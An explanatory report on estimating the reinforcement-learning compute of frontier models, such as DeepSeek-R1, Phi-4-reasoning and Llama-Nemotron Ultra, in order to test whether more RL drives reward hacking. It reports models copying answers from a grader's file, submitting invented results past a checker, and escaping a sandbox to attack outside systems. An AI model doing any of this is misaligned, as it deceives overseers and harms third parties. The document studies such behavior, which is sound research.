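# Estimating the reinforcement-learning compute of frontier AI models to study trends in misbehavior

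## Reinforcement learning, misbehavior and the trend in question

In reinforcement learning, an AI model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Since 2024, developers of frontier language models, the most capable ones at any given time, have used rapidly growing amounts of computation for this training. Over the same period, testers have repeatedly caught such models cheating, for instance by copying from an answer file or submitting invented results. Some researchers think the growth in reinforcement learning is driving this misbehavior. Checking that across models requires knowing the share of test runs in which each model misbehaves and the amount of computation used for its reinforcement learning, which developers rarely publish.

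### The stages of training

A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page differs from following instructions helpfully and safely.

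Developers deal with this in post-training, which covers everything after pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used a recipe that became standard. Their 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model to reproduce them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model toward outputs that the reward model scored highly. The last two steps make up reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters preferred the outputs of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

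The grader in that scheme is a model that predicts human preferences. For a mathematics problem or a program, a developer can instead check whether the final answer matches the correct one or the program passes its tests. Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains on scores from these checks. It produced the "reasoning models" that began to appear in late 2024, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

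### One coding task, from attempt to update

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's account of how it trained its models R1 and R1-Zero, gives enough detail to follow a single task through training. In one of its programming problems, the program is given a word and a number k. It must count the stretches of the word in which every letter present occurs exactly k times and neighboring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet.

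The model generates 16 separate attempts at the problem. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and consists of some reasoning followed by a program. No human reads them. Software runs each program on a set of test cases, inputs for which the right output is already on file. Suppose four programs pass and score 1, while twelve fail and score 0. (DeepSeek adds a reward for correct formatting, with the same weight. Suppose all 16 attempts earn it, so that it makes no difference to the comparison.) The algorithm then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

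$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a value of +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of passing attempts somewhat more probable and those of failing attempts less so. A cap limits how far one update can move the model. If all sixteen attempts pass, or all fail, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

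Each training step covers 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. During that run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing successive checkpoints shows how the model's behavior changes within a run.

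The update depends only on the score. A program that counts the stretches correctly and one that just prints the expected answers to those test cases both earn a 1, so training strengthens both in the same way.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls such a flaw misspecification. A reward function is misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match what its designer prefers.

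In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) built realistic multi-step computer tasks that left such openings and recorded what models did with them. One task was to find the identifiers of certain records in a 50-megabyte server log. Doing this honestly takes roughly eight commands. In one run, OpenAI's o3 used two commands to list the contents of the task folder, where it found a file that belonged to the grader, and copy the precomputed answers from that file. Another task was to build and evaluate a small machine-learning model in five stages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checks submissions, worked out that it never loads the model file, and submitted made-up performance figures with an empty file.

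Those episodes come from tests of finished models. Hacking also happens during training, where it does more lasting damage because each update reinforces it. When DeepSeek trained a model against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the trained model's results on Codeforces, a programming-competition site, got worse. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second reinforcement-learning stage, and warned that more steps with these rewards may lead to hacking.

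Well before reasoning models, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied whether more capable agents hack their rewards more in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four environments with faulty rewards and varied the agents' capability in several ways, including training time. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases this shift happened abruptly at a capability threshold, which is a reason not to assume a smooth trend.

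### The hypothesis and its mechanism

The hypothesis is that the harder a developer optimizes a model against imperfect graders, the more often the model learns to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI-safety organization Apollo Research, makes the most direct argument for it. The study argues that tracking the grader's preferences scores well in many environments, so further training should make models more likely to discover that strategy and rely on it. It calls the resulting disposition reward-seeking. *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, says that reinforcement learning "naturally creates temptations for models to misbehave".

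The mechanism starts with the grader, which reduces the many things a developer wants from a piece of work to a single score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this score as a lossy compression of the real aim, under which a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same number. Automatic tests are also narrow, although they look safer than a reward model, because they check only the final output and not how the model reached it.

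Over millions of training attempts, a model will sometimes stumble on a shortcut that the grader fails to rule out. The shortcut often takes less work than doing the task honestly, as when it needs two commands instead of eight. The training update makes the shortcut more likely, so it appears in more of the next attempts and earns reward again. Wang and colleagues point out that a high score mostly reflects good work early in a run. Under strong optimization, the score becomes a less reliable sign of quality. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

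Reinforcement learning can turn particular tricks into a general habit of working out what the grader checks and supplying exactly that. This habit helps in nearly every environment, while reading a stray answer file helps only where such a file exists. Training across many environments therefore rewards the habit more consistently than it rewards any single trick.

More reinforcement learning won't necessarily produce more misbehavior. Training reinforces an exploit only if the model can reach a flaw to exploit, and developers can fix flawed graders. DeepSeek didn't use reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen how easily models exploit them during large-scale training. In Thaman's tests, simple changes that removed opportunities for exploits cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms) without reducing task success. Released models also go through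 safety training. A heavily trained model could well misbehave less than a lightly trained one if it had tighter graders or better safety training, and compute estimates don't measure either of these factors.

### The plot that would test it

An obvious check is to plot each model's misbehavior rate on a common test against its reinforcement-learning compute. If the hypothesis is right, the rate should rise with compute.

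Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing for AI, estimated that reinforcement learning used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, around $10^{23}$ for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and about $6 \times 10^{23}$ for DeepSeek-R1. The largest figure is 15,000 times the smallest. On an ordinary axis one meter long, with R1 at the far end, Phi-4-reasoning would sit less than a tenth of a millimeter from zero. A logarithmic axis instead gives equal lengths to equal ratios. Each factor of ten, or order of magnitude, takes up one unit, so Phi-4-reasoning and R1 are a little over four units apart.

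Legibility is only part of the case for the logarithm. The benefits of training also tend to arrive per multiplication of compute rather than per addition. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted the AIME accuracy of o1, the company's first reasoning model, against training compute on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy climbed smoothly. If misbehavior followed the same pattern, the simplest description would be

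$$m = a + b \, \log_{10} C$$

where $m$ is the misbehavior rate, $C$ the compute, and $b$ the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. With a $b$ of 3, a model with a hundred times the compute would misbehave in six more runs out of every hundred. OpenAI's chart had an easier job, since it followed one model, whereas the misbehavior plot would have to mix models from different developers.

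Forecasters could use the slope $b$ to estimate how much misbehavior would rise with another large increase in training compute, such as the additional order of magnitude OpenAI (2025) reported for o3. The slope would also help evaluators outside the companies, who often can test only the finished model, choose which releases to examine most closely. A developer deciding whether to scale up a run could weigh the predicted rise in misbehavior against the expected gain in performance. Researchers are already attempting related forecasts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict from the training data whether fine-tuning will significantly raise a model's rate of a given misaligned behavior.

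Events in the summer of 2026 made such forecasts more urgent. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI models working on a cybersecurity benchmark hacked out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers. Anthropic then disclosed three past incidents in which its Claude models had attacked other organizations' systems. Many of the models involved were running without their usual cybersecurity guardrails. These incidents show that misbehavior can reach real targets, but without a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, they can't be used to calculate a rate for the vertical axis.

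### Conditions for an informative plot

Outsiders do not know most of the RL compute values on the horizontal axis. Epoch AI calls public information on the subject sparse. It could estimate values for the three models above but had no absolute figure for o1. It also notes that supervised fine-tuning on worked examples of reasoning can be a major part of building a reasoning model, which makes it less clear what the compute figure should include.

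The misbehavior rates on the vertical axis depend heavily on the test. Thaman found exploit rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, judged 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents to be reward hacking. Because the two tests use different tasks and offer different opportunities to cheat, the gap says little about the models, and the rates should not be plotted on the same axis. Even within BAITBENCH, differences between models may partly be due to software harnesses, since each model ran in its native one.

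Thaman's 13 models are also a small sample, and plotting each one requires both an estimate of its reinforcement-learning compute and a measure of its misbehavior. None of the three models in Epoch AI's comparison is among the 13. R1-Zero is, and DeepSeek has published enough about its training to support a compute estimate. Eleven of the others come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and researchers would have to infer their compute from indirect evidence.

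Even if the data points exist and show misbehavior rising with reinforcement-learning compute, compute might not be the cause. A confounder, meaning a third factor that affects both, can produce the same slope. Thaman asks whether reinforcement learning increases reward hacking or merely accompanies other changes, such as growing capability. Højmark and colleagues expect models that better understand their own situation, including when a grader is watching, to discover reward-seeking more readily even if reinforcement-learning compute stays fixed. The models at the two ends of Thaman's range also differ in many ways besides compute. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0%, is a commercial release from Anthropic, while R1-Zero, at 13.9%, is a DeepSeek model that went straight from pre-training into reinforcement learning.

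The difficulty arises even within one training run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured a precursor of reward hacking at successive checkpoints and found that it accounted for 77% of the variation in misaligned answers to unrelated questions. However, both quantities rise during training, and the paper acknowledges that the fit alone could reflect a shared time trend. Its stronger evidence is that the precursor began to rise about 45 steps before the misalignment did. A plot of finished models cannot show this order, because each model contributes only one compute figure and one misbehavior rate.

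## What counts as reinforcement-learning compute

For this hypothesis, the horizontal axis should show the number of arithmetic operations used to generate, grade and learn from a model's attempts in its final reinforcement-learning run. The final run is the one that produced the released model, so trial runs are excluded. If the released model went through several reinforcement-learning stages, as DeepSeek-R1 did, they all count.

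### Building the count

A language model with $N$ active parameters needs about $2ND$ FLOP to generate $D$ tokens, because each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only those count toward $N$.

Learning from those tokens takes about three times as much compute as generating them. The training software runs each rollout through the model again, which takes another $2ND$. It then works backward through the layers. Each layer needs two more calculations of the same size, one to pass the training signal to the previous layer and one to work out how its own parameters should change. These add $4ND$, for a total of $6ND$. Both formulas leave out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. That compute grows with the length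 of the text, so the formulas underestimate the total for very long rollouts.

A model that learns exactly once from every token it generates uses $8ND$. Real runs are less tidy, and a more general formula is

$$C \approx 2N D_{\text{gen}} + 6N D_{\text{learn}} + C_{\text{other}}$$

where $D_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of tokens generated and $D_{\text{learn}}$ the number used in updates, counting a token again each time an update reuses it. $C_{\text{other}}$ covers the helper models. A reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, reads the rollouts so that the algorithm can penalize drifting too far from it. A critic predicts the score that an attempt will earn, and learns alongside the main model. DeepSeek's method of comparing attempts within a group makes a critic unnecessary. A grader model may also read and score each rollout.

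Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters, without a critic, for 1,000 updates that each use 1,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens. These rollouts total 10 billion tokens, and the model generates another 10 billion in rollouts that the developer discards, for instance because every attempt at a problem earned the same score. A grader with 10 billion parameters processes all 20 billion tokens. Software also tests each of the 2 million rollouts for one minute on an ordinary processor that performs 10 billion operations per second.

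| Component | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating all rollouts | $2 \times 10^{11} \times (2 \times 10^{10})$ | $4 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Learning from the kept half | $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{10}$ | $6 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Reference model, kept half only | $2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{10}$ | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Grader model | $2 \times 10^{10} \times (2 \times 10^{10})$ | $4 \times 10^{20}$ |
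| Tests on ordinary processors | $(2 \times 10^{6}) \times 60 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Total | | about $1.24 \times 10^{22}$ |

Running the tests adds only about 0.01% to the compute, although it can add a lot of waiting time. A critic as large as the main model would add another $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP for its learning passes. A researcher who applied only the $6ND$ rule to the kept tokens would get $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of two without the critic and three with it, or 0.3 to 0.5 units on a base-10 logarithmic axis. Epoch AI used 6 FLOP per parameter per token for Phi-4-reasoning and did not count generation separately. Including generation would raise the estimate by a third, or 0.12 units. Errors of this size matter much more when models lie close together than when they lie several units apart.

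### Quantities that are easy to confuse with it

Post-training compute is broader than reinforcement-learning compute because it includes supervised fine-tuning. Total training compute also includes pre-training, which usually makes up most of it. The total is a poor substitute for reinforcement-learning compute because the share used for reinforcement learning varies so much between models. Epoch AI puts reinforcement learning at under 0.01% of pre-training compute for Phi-4-reasoning and about 20% for DeepSeek-R1.

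"Reasoning training", which Epoch AI uses to mean reinforcement learning on difficult problems, is vaguer. For example, when OpenAI presented a chart comparing o1 and o3, the presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI infers that it was reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the axis showed total training compute, a model with so little would be unlikely to score that well. Even if the inference is right, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company counted generation, graders or discarded rollouts.

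Compute used for experiments is also separate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) distinguishes the run behind a released model from the scaling experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models that precede it. Its "final training run" includes pre-training, so its totals do not measure reinforcement-learning compute alone.

Answering a user takes the same $2ND$ compute per response as generating a rollout, but the model isn't updated afterward. A model that thinks for longer before answering therefore uses more compute without being trained any further.

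### The European Commission's counting rules

Regulators have had to make similar decisions about what counts toward total training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, explain how developers should calculate a model's training compute.

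The annex on compute doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so the general rules apply. Under those rules, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The Act itself lists fine-tuning and synthetic data generation alongside pre-training. The learning passes of reinforcement learning update the model's parameters, so developers should count them too.

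The rule on synthetic data probably also covers the compute used to generate rollouts. If a model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the developer should count the compute used to generate it, including any samples that were discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, but counts the compute for all 100. Rollouts fit this description well, since they are private text that a model generates for training. The case is weaker for models that don't pose systemic risk. For these, the guidelines count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which may or may not include generating rollouts.

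Developers may leave out the training of reward models, value functions (also called critics), and teacher models. They may also leave out evaluations and research that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it. The Commission doesn't specify whether running a reward model or a reference model counts.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue for a much wider count that includes teacher models and abandoned development branches. They worry that developers will otherwise move work into exempt categories. That is a good reason for a regulator to count widely, but it would be a mistake to do so when plotting misbehavior, because an abandoned branch never changed the released model.

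A developer whose model passes the threshold reports only the model's total compute to the Commission, to two significant figures. Even an accurate report would therefore not show how much compute went to reinforcement learning. The guidelines also accept an error of 30%, so if reinforcement learning makes up a tenth of the total, the accepted error is three times the reinforcement-learning compute. Casper and colleagues would require itemized reports that an auditor can check, which could provide a separate figure for reinforcement learning.

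### Chip-hours, dollars, tokens and updates

When a developer publishes how long its chips ran instead of how many tokens it processed, a researcher can estimate compute from the hardware:

$$C = n \times t \times P \times U$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $t$ is the run time in seconds, $P$ is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and $U$ is utilization, the share of that peak speed that the job achieves.

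Utilization tends to be lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. In pre-training, the whole text already exists, so a chip can process many tokens at once and use each parameter it fetches from memory for many calculations. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again at every step and is idle much of the time while it loads them. Generating many rollouts at once helps, but chips can still sit idle while the longest rollouts finish or a tool runs on another machine.

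Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15–35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5–20% in the main text of their article and 1–10% in the appendix. Nobody seems to have published a measurement that would settle which of these assumptions are right. Changing the assumed utilization from 1% to 20% multiplies a compute estimate by twenty, which moves it 1.3 units on the log10 axis. Leaving out a reference model or a critic causes a far smaller error.

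Peak speed, $P$, is uncertain too. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's H100 chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia generated rollouts in 8-bit and updated the model in 16-bit, so the right value of $P$ depends on how much time each step took. The European Commission counts an operation the same at any precision, which simplifies counting FLOP but doesn't help convert chip-hours into FLOP.

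Measuring compute in dollars also requires a rental price, which Denain and Wu assume is $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Two hypothetical runs show how much the choice of unit can matter. Both use chips with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second and train on each token once. Run A trains a small model on long tasks with a lot of waiting for tools. Run B trains a model ten times larger on short problems.

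| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens | 200 billion | 40 billion |
| Updates | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Compute ($8ND$) | $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | $3.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP |
| Utilization | 5% | 20% |
| Chip-hours | about 89,000 | about 44,000 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Cost | about $133,000 | about $133,000 |

Run B used twice as many FLOP as Run A, but Run A used twice as many chip-hours, four times as many updates and five times as many tokens. The two runs cost the same in dollars. A researcher who estimates some models' compute from budgets and others' from token counts could rank the models incorrectly even if every source is accurate.

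### Hard cases

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs. A student that had no reinforcement learning has zero reinforcement-learning compute, even if its teacher had a lot. Zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, so the student belongs in a separate group beside the plot, with the teacher's compute recorded as background. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would count updates that were never made to the student's parameters. Ignoring the teacher is also risky, because a student can copy behaviors that the teacher learned from its graders.

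Many models learn from another model's outputs and also do their own reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, Phi-4-reasoning learned from the outputs of OpenAI's o3-mini before its own short reinforcement-learning run, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra learned from those of DeepSeek-R1. The compute for their own runs belongs on the axis, with a mark to show that it may understate how much reinforcement learning shaped the model. Casper and colleagues similarly object that DeepSeek's reported cost of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3 left out the training of R1, the teacher used to improve it.

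If a release continues an earlier model's run, its total should include the earlier model's compute. For example, if the earlier model used $10^{22}$ FLOP and the new release adds $2 \times 10^{21}$, the new release should be plotted at $1.2 \times 10^{22}$. The European Commission likewise counts the compute used to produce any weights that a model starts from. Denain and Wu avoid counting a shared base model twice, but they are adding up a company's spending, where double counting would inflate the sum. Because the two releases share most of their training, they shouldn't be treated as independent evidence.

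When another company does the extra training, the Commission generally treats that company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. Nvidia's reinforcement-learning stage for Llama-Nemotron Ultra used under 1% of the base model's pre-training compute, so it would fall far short by itself. The plot shouldn't use this threshold because, as Casper and colleagues point out, modest further development can substantially change what a capable model can do.

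Some runs generate many rollouts but make few updates. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 100 billion tokens and learns from only a tenth of them. Generation takes $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and learning takes $6 \times 10^{21}$, so the total to plot is $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A run that learned from every token could reach the same total with a third as many generated tokens and more than three times as much learning compute. Whether the discarded rollouts mattered depends on why the developer discarded them. If the developer kept the highest-scoring attempts, the discarded ones helped determine what the model learned. If every attempt at a problem earned the same score, the discarded ones had no effect on what it learned. Estimates should therefore list generation and learning compute separately where possible.

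Finally, a developer may train for both capability and safety in one run. Suppose 20% of a $10^{22}$ FLOP run rewards the model for refusing dangerous requests and reporting its work honestly. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risk, but they concede that the line is hard to draw. The plot should use the full $10^{22}$ FLOP, because outsiders rarely know the split and removing the safety portion would move the model by only 0.1 units on the axis. The safety portion could have a much larger effect on the misbehavior rate, so the split, if known, should have its own column.

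### Compute and optimization pressure

The hypothesis is about optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes a model toward whatever its graders reward. Compute can change without a matching change in this pressure, because it also depends on the size of the model and the length of its rollouts. A thousand updates take ten times as much compute in a model with ten times as many parameters, even if the tasks, scores and number of attempts are the same. A rollout of 100,000 tokens takes at least a hundred times as much compute as one of 1,000 tokens, yet each may receive a single score.

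Changes in rollout length can also distort trends within a single run. If average rollout length grows in proportion to the number of updates so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of updates, so a hundredfold increase in compute yields only ten times as many updates. A misbehavior trend could therefore be twice as steep when plotted against the logarithm of updates as when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

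Counting updates removes the effect of model size and rollout length, but an update isn't a standard unit. One developer may use 500 rollouts per update and another 10,000, and the algorithm can also affect how much each update changes the model.

Distance from the starting model is closer to what the hypothesis needs, because it measures how far behavior has moved. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

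$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to a response $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. The average runs over responses from the trained model. The distance is zero if training changed nothing, and it grows as training makes previously unlikely responses more likely. Calculating it requires probabilities from both models, and outsiders normally can't get these for closed models. A large distance isn't necessarily a bad sign, since learning a new format or getting better at mathematics can also produce one.

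The number of passes over the same tasks measures repetition, which neither compute nor the number of updates can show. In one of the European Commission's examples, a language model goes through 61 billion tokens of data 164 times. The Commission counts this as 10 trillion training tokens, as if every token had been new. Likewise, in reinforcement learning, a million attempts at 1,000 tasks take as much compute as a million attempts at 100,000 tasks of the same length. Repetition gives a model more chances to find the flaw in a particular grader, though variety might do more to encourage a general habit of working out what graders check. It isn't obvious which would produce more misbehavior on a new test.

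Compute is still the practical choice for comparing models across companies because it is the only measure here that outsiders can even roughly estimate for most closed models. It works best as a stand-in for pressure when the models share a developer, a size and a training method. When developers publish the number of updates, the number of tasks and the weights before and after training, researchers can check whether a trend against compute also appears against the other measures.

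## Estimates from published training details

Some developers publish enough about their training for outsiders to estimate its reinforcement-learning compute. Outsiders can apply the previous section's token formula to a count of attempts, or its hardware formula to chip-hours. Most disclosures leave out one input, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well that input is guessed. DeepSeek eventually published both kinds of figure for R1-Zero, so the two methods can be compared. The comparison shows that an early estimate, which Epoch AI later reused, was about 65 times too high.

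### Token counts: Phi-4-reasoning

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes two Microsoft models with 14 billion parameters each. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning with supervised fine-tuning alone and used reinforcement learning only for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Epoch AI's estimate of $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP of reinforcement-learning compute for "Phi-4-reasoning" therefore applies to the plus version.

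Epoch AI's calculation has three lines:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 90 steps × 64 problems × 8 attempts | 46,080 |
| Tokens | 46,080 × 10,000 | about 460 million |
| FLOP | 6 × (14 billion) × (460 million) | about $3.9 \times 10^{19}$ |

The number of attempts comes from Microsoft's figures. Epoch AI guessed the 10,000 tokens per attempt from the visual midpoint of a chart of response lengths, and said it was unclear whether that was the true average.

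At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, which includes generation, the estimate rises to $5.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. At that rate, an average of 5,000 tokens per attempt would give $2.6 \times 10^{19}$, and an average of 20,000 would give $1.0 \times 10^{20}$. Because Microsoft disclosed the other inputs, the total would reach only $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ even if every attempt ran to 32,000 tokens, the maximum length in its fine-tuning.

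The fine-tuning before this stage ran for roughly 16,000 steps of 32 examples, each up to 32,000 tokens long, or about 16 billion tokens in all. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, more than 25 times the reinforcement-learning compute of the plus version.

### Chip-hours: Llama-Nemotron Ultra

Nvidia's largest model in the *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) report has 253 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that its reinforcement learning on reasoning problems took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed the chips would have performed

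$$140{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 5.0 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization, which gives $1.5 \times 10^{23}$. It based the 30% on large-scale training in general, where 30–40% is typical, and warned that reinforcement learning might differ. Denain and Wu later gave lower ranges for reinforcement learning, of 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Nvidia's run mixed 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so the table below shows the chip's peak speed for each.

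| Utilization | FLOP at the 16-bit peak | FLOP at the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (first assumption) | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 20% | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 10% | $5.0 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 5% | $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 1% | $5.0 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{22}$ |

The right answer lies somewhere between the two columns. Assuming 5–20% utilization instead of 30% lowers the 16-bit estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 6. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, 5–20% utilization corresponds to 12–50 billion tokens, so even a rough token count would narrow the estimate more than any argument about typical utilization could.

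The 140,000 hours also exclude Nvidia's short final phase of training for instruction-following and human preferences. Any reinforcement learning in that phase belongs in the total, but the omission is probably small.

Reinforcement learning accounts for a small part of this model's training compute, however it is counted. Nvidia started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to pre-train, and cut it down to a smaller and faster network. Nvidia then used 65 billion tokens of distillation and 88 billion of further pre-training to recover the lost performance. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this recovery training used about $2.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is more than reinforcement learning used if utilization was 20% or lower.

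### DeepSeek-R1: the early estimate

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Ege Erdil estimated its compute in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek had not yet published its batch size (the number of attempts used for each update) or its chip-hours. Erdil read the number of updates and the average length of an attempt from charts in DeepSeek's first report. He took the batch size from an earlier DeepSeek project, which used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts at each. He estimated that the stage that produced R1-Zero used about 2 trillion tokens and $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Epoch AI later adopted this figure for R1 and put it at about 20% of the $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP used in pre-training.

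Erdil's 8 FLOP per parameter per token is calculated differently from the factor of 8 in the previous section. DeepSeek's models use an unusual attention mechanism that requires a lot of arithmetic during generation. Erdil estimated that, at an average length of 4,000 tokens, this doubles generation compute from 2 to 4 FLOP per parameter per token. He then added 4 for the backward pass but left out the forward pass before it. Including that forward pass and a reference model would raise the factor to about 12.

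He named the batch size as his largest source of uncertainty and suggested that 512 questions per update was quite plausible, which would halve the estimate. The true figure was 32, which DeepSeek published in a longer version of its report. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, gives the same settings.

| Input | Erdil's value | Value from later disclosures | Erdil's error |
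|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 | 1.3 times too low |
| Questions per update | 1,024 | 32 | 32 times too high |
| Attempts per question | 64 | 16 | 4 times too high |
| Tokens per attempt | 4,000 | about 6,000 | 1.5 times too low |
| Total tokens | 2.1 trillion | about 32 billion | about 65 times too high |
| FLOP (factor of 8) | $6.2 \times 10^{23}$ | about $9.5 \times 10^{21}$ | about 65 times too high |

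The figure of 6,000 tokens per attempt is still an inference. After 8,200 updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and the average length jumped. If attempts averaged 4,000 tokens before the change and about 13,500 after it, the overall average is 6,000. An overall average of 10,000 is a generous upper limit, because it would require the last 2,200 updates to average more than 32,000 tokens. For R1-Zero's total compute, 4,000 tokens and a factor of 8 give a low estimate of $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, while 10,000 tokens and a factor of 12 give a high estimate of $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

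DeepSeek generated attempts in sets of 8,192 and split each set into 16 updates of 512. *DeepSeek-R1* defines a training step as a single update, so each of the 10,400 steps used 512 attempts. Counting a full set for each step would overestimate the compute sixteenfold.

### Checking the estimate against chip-hours

The longer version of DeepSeek's report also has a table of chip-hours. R1-Zero ran on 512 H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. R1 took 41,000, and creating fine-tuning data took 5,000. DeepSeek prices the total of 147,000 chip-hours at \$2 each, or \$294,000. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* described this as the company's first released estimate of R1's training costs. The \$294,000 excludes pre-training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which Erdil puts at 2.66 million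 chip-hours and about \$5.3 million.

Denain and Wu give the H800's peak speed as $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and $1.513 \times 10^{15}$ for 8-bit numbers. At peak speed for the whole run, the R1-Zero chips would have performed $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 16-bit or $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ in 8-bit. Erdil's estimate is higher than both, so if these speeds are right, the run could not have used that much compute.

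Applying the 5–20% utilization range to the 16-bit peak gives $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ to $7.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and makes the early estimate 8 to 34 times too high. The token count gives a lower figure, about $9.5 \times 10^{21}$. The two methods can be reconciled by working out what utilization the token count implies:

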